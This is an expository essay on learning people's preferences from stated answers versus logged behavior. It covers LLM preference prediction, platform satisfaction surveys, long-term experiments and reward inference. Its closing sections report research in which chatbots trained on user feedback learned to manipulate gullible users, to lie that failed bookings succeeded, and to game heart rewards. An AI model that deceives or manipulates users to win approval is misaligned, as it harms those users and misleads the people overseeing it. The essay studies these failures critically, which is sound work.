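| Written instructions | 71% | 9.2 |
| The first 13 choices | 74% | 9.6 |

The difference between choices and instructions was statistically significant but small, less than half a choice out of 13. The AI needed only two past choices to do as well as it did with instructions, if they came from the harder or more revealing questions. Two choices from easy questions weren't enough, presumably because most people answer those the same way.

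The subjects' instructions did worse mainly because people left things out. Words can express such preferences, since an AI got 73% right when it received only instructions that Claude had written from a subject's 13 choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' own averaged 239.

People with less consistent preferences had more trouble putting them into words. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so switching from the $30 to the $45 violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Many people switch anyway, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Each such inconsistency in a subject's first choices was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the AI that had the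 instructions and 2.6 points for the AI that had the choices.

The averages also don't show the large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Subjects couldn't tell which group they were in. When they had to pick one AI to decide for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. When the AIs received both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

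Ellis and Huang treat people's later choices as the truth, so their test can't detect choices that people regret. Ben, for example, wants four videos but watches ten. An AI that had seen his history would correctly predict that he will keep watching, while one that had read "stop me after four" would predict wrongly but serve him better. Such regret probably mattered little for small lotteries, and Ellis and Huang leave cases where stated and revealed preferences diverge to future work. But their result can't be applied to social media feeds, or to anything else that people use more than they want to.

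### Priorities and comments in the PRISM dataset

When stated priorities fail to predict behavior, the cause may also be how researchers measured the behavior. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders to say how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held several conversations in which up to four AI models answered the same opening question, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The paper analyzes 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people.

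The researchers first looked for each priority in the text of the answers, measuring creativity by how varied the vocabulary was and safety by the number of phrases that expressed caution. On average, people who put a high priority on a quality did not favor answers with the matching feature noticeably more than others did. From this result alone, an analyst could have concluded that people don't know what they want.

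But cautious phrases had almost nothing to do with whether people found an answer safe. Chen and colleagues therefore looked instead at how creative, safe or factual other participants had found each model. This time the priorities did match, and people who cared relatively more about creativity gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found creative. Models that did well on one quality tended to do well on all, which makes the qualities hard to separate, but some of the match remained after the researchers accounted for participants' general impression of each model.

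The researchers learned little from the sliders about length, which had the strongest link to ratings of any feature they measured. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. The researchers hadn't asked participants how long they wanted answers to be, but some mentioned it in open-ended comments. People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in their other conversations, and people who asked for longer ones rewarded it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations to predict later ratings.

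The comments were more informative because they were about something concrete and people could raise subjects the survey's designers had left out. But the software that searched the comments for requests was crude. About three quarters of the requests it flagged were real, but it missed roughly four out of five real requests, mostly indirect ones such as a request for more examples.

Knowing more about each person hardly helped to predict which answers they would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding people's comments raised this by only 0.13 percentage points, and adding feature preferences inferred from their past ratings didn't raise it at all. A better model of the average user raised it by 1.11 points. With about six conversations per person, neither the comments nor the ratings provided enough information for much personalization.

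### Judgments that change within two weeks

What people say and what they do may differ partly because people give different answers at different times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past crimes. Participants completed sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session.

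People changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. AI models trained on the answers of the least consistent people had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher in predicting them than models of the most consistent people. Part of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer nine times out of ten, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong once in ten. Ellis and Huang's 74% may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

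Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have decided after some thought which facts mattered. An AI should ignore changes caused by fatigue and learn from those caused by reflection, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it can't tell the two apart using choices alone.

Asking people why they changed their minds might help, though they may only offer a plausible theory. Showing them both answers and asking which one they stand by would probably be more useful. They can decide that without knowing what caused the change, and their considered judgment comes closer to their values than either quick answer.

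### Interviewers, self-flattery and volunteers

An interviewer's wording and manner can affect the answers, as the swapped photographs showed. A designer who asks users about her own design will probably hear more praise than a stranger would. Companies can have someone else interview users, starting with open questions and mentioning the feature the company cares about only at the end. They can also have the transcripts coded by people who don't know which answer the team hopes for, as Johansson and colleagues did.

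People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Nisbett and Wilson discuss experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger in an emergency when others were present. The experimenters asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the others had influenced them, and they always said no. Some may not have known, but Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people have a strong motive to deny something so unflattering.

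Asking about a particular occasion, as in a critical-incident interview, helps to reduce flattering self-descriptions. An answer to "What did you eat last night?" is harder to embellish than an answer to "Do you cook healthy meals?", especially when the interview takes place in the person's kitchen. Anonymous questionnaires can help with embarrassing subjects. Researchers can also attach a cost to the answer, as Allcott and colleagues did when they measured how much people would pay for limits on their phone use.

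The people who agree to take part are another source of error. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 participants but could analyze only 404, because the others failed attention checks or completed fewer than three sessions. Those who kept coming back may have been more conscientious than the rest, and perhaps more consistent.

A company can use its logs to partly correct for the overrepresentation of heavy users in surveys. Suppose heavy users make up 20% of a product's users but 60% of survey respondents, and that 70% of heavy users and 30% of light users like a new design. The raw result is 54% in favor. If the company weights each group by its actual share of users, the result falls to 38%, so the design no longer has majority support.

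Weighting corrects only for differences the company can see. People who look after a sick parent may be too busy to answer, and the company can't identify them from the log. A company can recruit at random instead of asking for volunteers, pay people properly for their time, offer a short phone call at a convenient hour, and seek out people who have stopped using the product.

### Which questions suit which method

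People can report fairly well what they were trying to do, what they were weighing and how something felt, but they are worse at estimating amounts and at naming influences they didn't notice.

| Question | Where to start | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people use the meal plan? | The log | Asking them to estimate it |
| Did moving the button lead more people to open it? | An A/B test | Asking whether the position influenced them |
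| What were they trying to do? | Observation, or an interview soon afterwards | Guessing from how long they stayed |
| Does speed or price matter more to them? | A direct question, checked against their choices | Relying on a general list of priorities |
| How many users cook for someone else? | A survey of a random sample | Counting mentions in a few interviews |
| Are they glad they did it? | A follow-up question after the results are in | Assuming so because they did it again |

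When a log and a user's own account disagree, which one to believe usually depends on the kind of question. If the woman with the shopping list says she uses the app most days and the log shows only Sundays, the company should believe the log, after checking that she doesn't also use another device. If the log shows that she left after forty seconds and she says she got what she came for, the company should believe her.

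## Adding survey answers and longer experiments to the metrics

A recipe company can phone a few hundred users to ask whether they got what they came for, but a video site with a billion viewers can't ask everyone about every clip. Instead, it surveys a small sample and uses software to predict how everyone else would have answered. Platforms also run some experiments for months or years, long enough for people who dislike a change to lose interest or leave.

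### From a few answers to a score for every video

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta uses survey answers to rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Every day, Meta asks people in some randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts each answer to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict it, partly from the main ranking model's predictions of what the person will do. The small model can then estimate an answer for any person and any video, and Meta includes that estimate in the score that ranks the videos.

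The core of such a score is typically a weighted sum of predictions, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) explain in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review that grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms. With a survey term, a simple version might be

score = w₁ × predicted minutes watched + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(good survey answer)

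where P is a probability and the company chooses the weights w. Suppose a minute of watching counts for 1 point, a certain like for 10 and a certain good answer for 4, and the app has to choose between two cooking videos for Ben.

| | Kitchen disasters | How to sharpen a knife |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted minutes watched | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of a like | 5% | 8% |
| Score without the survey term | 3.5 | 2.8 |
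| Chance of a good survey answer | 40% | 70% |
| Score with the survey term | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The survey term puts the knife video first. Any weight above about 2.3 would do this, because the knife video trails by 0.7 points without the survey term and leads by 0.3 in the chance of a good answer. With a weight of 4, the company treats a 25-point rise in that chance as equal to one minute of watching. The company can't learn from the survey whether that weight is right. Platforms often look for the weights that keep the most people coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them.

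### How good the guesses are

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is unpredictable, since people don't always give the same answer twice. But even a weak prediction can improve a feed on average when a platform uses it billions of times.

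Meta reports that when its new model predicts that a video matches someone's interests, it is right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for its earlier rules of thumb. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together with the share of real matches that each method found, these figures imply that about 39% of the survey answers counted as a match. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules.

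Meta then ran an A/B test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are encouraging, but they come from the kind of survey that the model learned to predict, so they don't measure whether people were better off in ways the question didn't cover. Meta also says that more people kept coming back, but gives no figure. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey predictions helps keep people coming back, although several platforms had told them that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term use.

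### From views to watch time to satisfaction

YouTube moved towards surveys after trying two simpler measures. Its search results and suggestions originally favored videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In a 2012 post, YouTube announced that it would instead favor videos that increased the time people spent watching, including time spent on whatever they watched next. If people watch more, YouTube wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

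YouTube's views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on recommendations there for more than a decade. The company accepted the drop because it trusted watch time more than views. But Goodrow also wrote that not all watch time is equal, and admitted that he had stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

A YouTube spokeswoman said the company shifted to "satisfaction" in 2016 (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*). By 2021, YouTube was measuring what it called valued watchtime. It asked people to rate a video from one to five stars and explain their high or low ratings, and it counted the time as valued only if they gave the video four or five stars. A model predicted how everyone else would answer, and engineers kept some real answers out of its training to check the predictions.

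Goodrow pointed out that people may be very satisfied with videos YouTube doesn't want to recommend, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. Surveys reach only people who chose to watch a video, and Bergen and Shaw note that loyal fans tend to give glowing answers. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the accuracy of some videos, trains software to imitate them, and lets these judgments override both viewers' behavior and their survey answers. This is paternalistic towards satisfied viewers, but false medical advice can also hurt people who never watched the video.

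In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". He gave the example of someone who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes. The weight given to each metric also varies between people and situations. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike may matter more on a phone, where the button is easier to press. Beaupré didn't give the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the surveys count.

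*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, gives a better idea of how YouTube now combines the evidence. It addresses the problem that a long watch on YouTube Shorts may come from enjoyment, passivity or inattention. Its model first estimates how much someone would watch or respond, given the video's length, the person's habits and the session so far. It then explains the difference between this estimate and what the person did with three hidden quantities, which represent how much the person watched, how actively they responded, and whether the response was positive or negative. The model learns the last of these partly from likes, dislikes and survey answers.

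The score used for ranking leaves out how actively people respond, because a strong reaction may be hostile. X's feed, which weighted replies heavily, could have benefited from a similar correction. In A/B tests, the new model raised what Chang and colleagues call a primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%. They don't define this metric, so it is hard to judge how much the improvement mattered to viewers.

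### What the predictions leave out

Very few people answer surveys. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, a questionnaire accompanies about 0.5% of video views and people click on fewer than 2% of them, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. The question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so most people who swipe away in disgust after three seconds never see it.

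Meta weights the answers it receives to correct for people who don't respond. *USM* (2024) describes a related method, in which a second model predicts who will submit a survey and engineers use its predictions to correct the first model. Both methods, like the weighting of heavy and light users, can't correct for something the data don't show, such as people skipping the question because they feel ashamed of what they watch.

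The company also has to choose its question in advance, and small changes in wording can change the answers. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that asking people whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. People almost always choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

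Companies can use this sensitivity to wording to get the answers they want. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but a question chosen this way provides little independent evidence that users want it.

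Even a well-chosen question about one video can miss how people feel about the whole session. Ben might give the eighth video four stars and still wish he had stopped after the fourth. A question asked halfway through a video also comes too early to capture the regret he feels the next morning.

The prediction brings back some of the original problem, because it again depends on behavior. Suppose the recipe company surveys people who open the meal plan for forty seconds and never look at a recipe, and 70% say they got what they needed. A model with no other information about these users will give each a 70% chance of being satisfied. This is an improvement, because the company will no longer treat every short visit as a failure. But the model can't distinguish the satisfied users from the other 30%, and unless the company asked in the survey, it still won't know that someone is copying a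 list for her father.

Kleinberg et al. found that behavioral data lacks a way to infer the state of mind behind an action. Survey answers partly fill this gap for groups of people with similar logged behavior, which is enough to correct a systematic mistake but often not enough to understand one person.

### Google's test of ads people stop noticing

Some mistakes show up in behavior if a company waits long enough. When a search engine shows more ads, people may click more at first but gradually learn that the ads aren't worth looking at, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they measured this.

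Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough to isolate the effect of learning, because seasons and other site updates also changed the difference between the groups, and could change it by more than learning did. The researchers ended each test by showing both groups the same page again, so any remaining difference in behavior had to come from what the groups had seen in the preceding months.

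For example, suppose one group sees two ads per page and clicks on 3% of them, or six clicks per 100 pages. Another group sees three ads per page and initially clicks on 2.2%, or 6.6 clicks, so the third ad looks worthwhile in a two-week test. After three months, the second group clicks on only 1.9%, or 5.7 clicks, so the extra ad now reduces the total. When both groups then see two ads, the first still clicks on 3% but the second clicks on only about 2.6%, and the difference measures how much the second group has learned to click less.

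To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the new page to a different random group of people each day. They could then compare each day's group with people who had seen the page for weeks.

These studies usually took about three months. The original paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, including the pages the ads led to. Google used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and, without interviewing anyone, reported that this was good for both users and the business.

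### Fewer notifications at Facebook

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a similar result from an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. These users used Facebook less at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually return more often, so it kept the experiment going for a year. Use slowly recovered and ended up higher than it would have been with more notifications.

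Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically run experiments for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. A test of that length would have favored sending more notifications. The data scientists used a longer experiment to see the later effects. They also recommended using the survey to help choose what to send, by picking notifications that a model predicts people will rate five out of five.

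Cunningham and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in two other cases. Facebook kept a holdout group for whom its ranking made less use of quality measures, such as those for clickbait. After a month this group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in YouTube's holdout group.

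Long experiments don't always favor the less engaging design. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter started a chronological holdout group in 2016, and people in it saw about 38% fewer tweets per day than other users. These results are evidence against the idea that people will come to prefer a plain chronological feed if they use it long enough, although the usual feeds also included quality measures and other improvements.

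A longer test can correct a metric when unhappy people eventually click less or leave. It would probably have shown whether the Bing users who got poor search results came back less often, as the engineers expected. But running a test longer doesn't help with Prime members who don't know they are paying, because they have no reason to react. Habits can make a longer test more misleading, because a feed that Ben finds increasingly hard to leave will look better every month.

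The rise in Facebook use after a year of fewer notifications would be weak evidence of a benefit by itself, since many people want to use social media less. It is more convincing because the team reported that users' satisfaction also improved.

Researchers can also add a question about value at the end of a long experiment. For years, Facebook showed no news feed ads to a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used real incentives to measure how much 53,083 users, some with ads and some without, valued access to Facebook. After nine years, they found no significant difference between the groups. The ads may bother people little, or useful ads may make up for annoying ones. Some people who hated the ads may also have already left Facebook, and a sample of current users would miss them.

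### Feeds designed from stated values

Surveys about single posts don't let people say what mix of posts they want. Kim and colleagues studied the feed as a whole by watching young Americans arrange a news feed for a fictional person.

Participants first took a survey in which they had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted in their ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a mismatch when someone reacted to low-quality news but gave that kind of post at most one coin.

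In the interviews, each of the 20 participants chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They explained which values should guide that person's feed, then ranked some of 15 posts and threw out the rest. Designing for someone else gave them less reason to make themselves look good. At the end, they compared their feed with one that ranked the posts by their number of Facebook reactions.

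Participants talked most about accuracy and balance between viewpoints. Eleven named accuracy or trustworthiness, nine wanted posts people could learn from, seven mentioned relevance, and five mentioned entertainment. Some also wanted to keep out inflammatory or overly dark posts.

These values often conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to increase hostility between the parties. Another was happy to include some entertainment but not politicians "throwing insults back and forth". Most participants put accuracy ahead of entertainment when they had to choose, but they still wanted a feed the fictional person would enjoy. Many moved a post up because a friend of that person had liked it. A formula with fixed weights could express some of these decisions, but a rule such as "put Fox News and CNN next to each other" depends on what else is in the feed.

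The finished feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than the feed ranked by reactions, and about as much variety in political views. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted removed much of the content from the other political side. The difference may come from asking about single tweets rather than a whole feed, because someone who doesn't want to see a particular opposing tweet may still want a balanced feed. People may also choose more balance for a fictional person than they would accept themselves, and the researchers had deliberately included both sides among the 15 posts.

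Four participants produced something closer to the feed ranked by reactions. Two had imagined themselves as a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two clearly stated that they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they needed help creating one because they didn't know which news sources were reliable.

Participants suggested giving users more control, including a slider for how varied the feed should be. Experience with existing platforms suggests that few people would use it. Cunningham and colleagues report that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users adjust their feeds. According to an internal Meta document they cite, 0.72% of Instagram users hid likes when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left likes hidden when that was the default.

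## Learning values from implicit feedback

Few people adjust their settings, so engineers would like AI systems to infer what people want from their ordinary behavior. Implicit feedback, such as copying an answer or rewording a question, takes no extra effort from users and accumulates in enormous amounts. But a system can learn from it only with some assumption about how people's behavior depends on what they want.

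### From choices to rewards

The most common assumption is that people usually choose what they value more, but not always. If the reward R(a) is a number for how much a person values option a, the person chooses a with a probability proportional to

exp(βR(a))

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the best option. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from this formula, searching for the values of R that make the observed choices most probable.

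Suppose an app keeps offering a reader a clickbait article and a long essay, and he picks the clickbait 73% of the time. With two options, the formula becomes

P(clickbait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is the reward of the clickbait minus the reward of the essay. At β = 1, a gap of +1 gives 73%, so the software concludes that he values the clickbait more, by 1.

But he might value the essay more, by 1, and feel an impulse worth 2 towards the clickbait whenever he sees the headline. His choices then depend on −1 + 2 = +1, and he again picks the clickbait 73% of the time. An app that responds by showing more clickbait would help the first reader and harm the second. After 10,000 choices, the software could estimate the total to within about 0.04, but it could not determine how much of that total was impulse.

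The app could have him choose the night before, when the headline isn't tempting him, but that wouldn't settle which he values more. Suppose he then picks the clickbait only 27% of the time, which fits a gap of −1. He may value the essay and give in to impulse in the moment, or he may enjoy the clickbait more and, when planning ahead, pick whatever makes him feel well read. The same ambiguity applies to the participants who set limits on their phone use in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Most people would trust the earlier choice in both cases, which is sensible, but that judgment doesn't come from the data.

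### Why simplicity doesn't help

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem remains even if an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The paper models behavior as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behavior the two produce together.

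Any reward function can fit the behavior if the planner is free to vary. The following four explanations all fit a reader who always picks the clickbait.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Clickbait | Rationally |
| The essay | By always doing the opposite of what he wants |
| To do whatever he in fact does | Rationally |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

An AI that acts on the wrong explanation of the reader's behavior can do a lot of damage. Whatever it does on his behalf, his behavior fits some reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

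Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, but this preference doesn't eliminate the silly explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. The shortest program for any explanation that fits can be turned into the third explanation by adding a few lines that run the program to find what he does and award one point for doing it. The third explanation's program is therefore never much longer than the shortest one available, and similar reasoning applies to the fourth. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what people want from its exact opposite.

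Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this claim about length but don't prove it, and the result about opposites doesn't depend on it.

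### What an interview can add

People work out what others want all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake, and call these normative assumptions. One might be that choices people make after thinking are closer to what they want than choices they make in a hurry. Engineers can build such an assumption into a system, and with enough data the system may be able to learn the rest.

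Interviews have the same problem, because talking is behavior too. If the reader says he would rather have read the essay, he may be saying so to seem cultivated. How much his answer should count depends on how often people say such things without meaning them.

Suppose an app's initial estimate is a 50% chance that a user prefers an essay to clickbait, and he says he does. If 80% of people who prefer the essay would say so, and 20% of people who prefer clickbait would say the same out of vanity, his answer raises the probability to 80%. If 60% of people who prefer clickbait would say it, the probability rises only to 57%. The company can't get these percentages from clicks. It has to start from some belief about when people are sincere, though it can make sincere answers more likely by giving people less reason to show off.

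Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of themselves are unstable, since they can change with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study they cite, some people changed their minds about which choice in the Allais paradox was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An interviewer can check for this instability by varying the order of the questions and presenting the best counterargument, neither of which is possible with a log. An answer that stays the same through both checks is better evidence of someone's values than one that changes.

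An interviewer can also ask how someone reached a decision. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and has to call or fold. She may call because she wants to win money and thinks her cards will win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want him to win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. Her move is the same in both cases, but anyone who could see her reasoning would know what she wanted. People can report such reasoning fairly well when they have consciously compared options, as Morris and colleagues found for choices between rental homes. So interviews can provide much of what behavioral data lacks, as long as the designers accept that people's accounts have some value as evidence.

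### Answers that nobody copied

Chatbot users rarely choose between two answers. They get one, and they may or may not do something with it that the company can log. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe two problems with training a reward model on such data. They use copying as their main example and assume that

copy = satisfied × ready to act

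where each term is 1 or 0. A user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in a situation where she would copy an answer she liked.

One problem is that the log has no event that indicates a dissatisfied user. A copy indicates a satisfied one, but the absence of a copy doesn't indicate dissatisfaction, because people often read a good answer and move on. Another problem is that the chance of a reaction depends on the kind of answer. Suppose people copy 60% of the factual answers that satisfy them, perhaps to paste them into a document, but only 5% of the satisfying replies in a conversation. Suppose also that the chatbot gives 1,000 answers of each kind and is better at conversation.

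| | Factual answers | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied the user | 500 | 800 |
| Copied | 300 | 40 |
| Satisfying but not copied | 200 | 760 |
| Not satisfying | 500 | 200 |

A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure would learn that factual answers succeed 30% of the time and conversational ones 4%. Training the chatbot on its scores would make it sound more like an encyclopedia, although users were happier with the conversation. Standard methods for data without negative labels don't solve this, because they usually assume that all uncopied answers are equally likely to be good. Here, 29% of the uncopied factual answers were satisfying, compared with 79% of the uncopied conversational ones.

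Wang and colleagues' correction works as follows:

1. One part of the software estimates the chance s that an answer satisfied the user. Another estimates the chance t that the user was ready to act.
2. The software counts every copied answer as satisfying. It divides each uncopied answer among the three remaining possibilities. The share for "satisfied but not ready to act" is s(1 − t)/(1 − st), the share for "ready to act but not satisfied" is (1 − s)t/(1 − st), and the share for "neither" is (1 − s)(1 − t)/(1 − st).
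3. The software retrains the first part, counting each uncopied answer as satisfying to the extent of the first share. It also retrains the second part, using the second share as evidence that the user was ready to act.
4. It repeats the process with the new estimates.

With the correct values for conversation, s = 0.8 and t = 0.05, the three shares are about 79%, 1% and 20%. The software therefore counts an uncopied reply as mostly a success.

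The researchers tested this on three public datasets in which people or AI models had already rated answers. They hid most of the ratings by simulating which users would react, then checked how well each method recovered them. Treating uncopied answers as failures explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings, while the correction explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The best competing methods came within about five percentage points of the correction. The tests used simulated reactions rather than real copying, so they show that the correction can work when people react the way it assumes.

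Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated shares are right, but the shares are hard to estimate. In the example, people copy 4% of conversational replies because 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, but 0.2 × 0.2 is also 0.04. If the software starts from s = 0.2 and t = 0.2, it counts the copied 4% as satisfying and adds a sixth of the other 96%, which makes 20%. This matches the starting estimate, so the software keeps it and wrongly classes four out of five conversations as disappointing. A real system can compare many prompts and answers, but this helps only if the engineers assume something about how satisfaction and readiness to act vary between them.

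The company could solve this particular problem by asking users whether they were satisfied. If it surveyed 400 randomly chosen users after a conversation, and they all answered, it would know the satisfied share to within about four percentage points. It could then work out how often satisfied users copy a reply, and use that rate to correct its estimates from millions of logged conversations.

Asking users would also test the assumption that copying an answer means approving of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong when people click by accident. Someone might also copy an answer to show a friend how bad it is.

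### Hearts that meant goodbye

Meta has tried training a chatbot on a signal that looks less ambiguous, the heart that Meta AI users can add to a message by pressing on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and calls hearts implicit feedback, but they are explicit, like a thumbs-up. Hearts still have both of the problems that affect copying. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one, and the researchers treated all the others as negatives.

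They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often people gave hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with a different weight on hearts in each, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

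| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often added a heart as they left a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the chatbot say goodbye. In one case, a user kept typing gibberish and the chatbot answered each message with another farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

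An A/B test that measured only hearts would have favored the most extreme version. Han and colleagues noticed the problem because they read conversations, much as a qualitative researcher would, and saw that hearts tended to come at the end. They don't report asking any users what a heart meant.

They had chosen hearts partly because hearts seemed to predict loyalty. New users who gave hearts to a share of messages ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this is a correlation, like the one between crashes and loyalty among Office 365 users, so a chatbot that collects more hearts may not bring more people back.

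Giving hearts less weight reduced the damage, and the researchers suggest that rewarding hearts only when an answer is also helpful might reduce it further. Neither change would make hearts a reliable measure of whether an answer was true. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for refusing requests that it should have refused.

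### Learning whom to manipulate

Someone will notice if a chatbot annoys everyone by saying goodbye too often, but behavior that appears only with certain users is harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

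In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users gullible and had them reward the chatbot for encouraging them, while the others rewarded good advice. When only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot still learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sensible advice. It could pick them out from the background information it received about each user, even when that information didn't mention that they were gullible.

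If encouraging the 2% of users who are gullible raises their approval from 50% to 100%, overall approval rises by one percentage point, which a company would be glad to see in an A/B test. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the problem either. The chatbot scored about the same on them after training with 2% gullible users as it had before.

In another setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data did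 little, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the study can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. It does show that a chatbot could learn to do this from a small number of such users, if it has some way to recognize them. The flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that real users' approval can also mislead, but there is no evidence that it picked out vulnerable people in this way.

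Armstrong and Mindermann warned that an AI that tries to satisfy a person's inferred wants can sometimes do better by changing the person than by serving them. For example, a company might show people manipulative ads, see them buy the product, and conclude that they had wanted it all along.

### Follow-up messages and edits

When users type "shorter, please," they give the reason for their reaction, which clicking a heart or copying a response leaves out. This is the best argument for learning from implicit feedback, and several recent studies have tested it.

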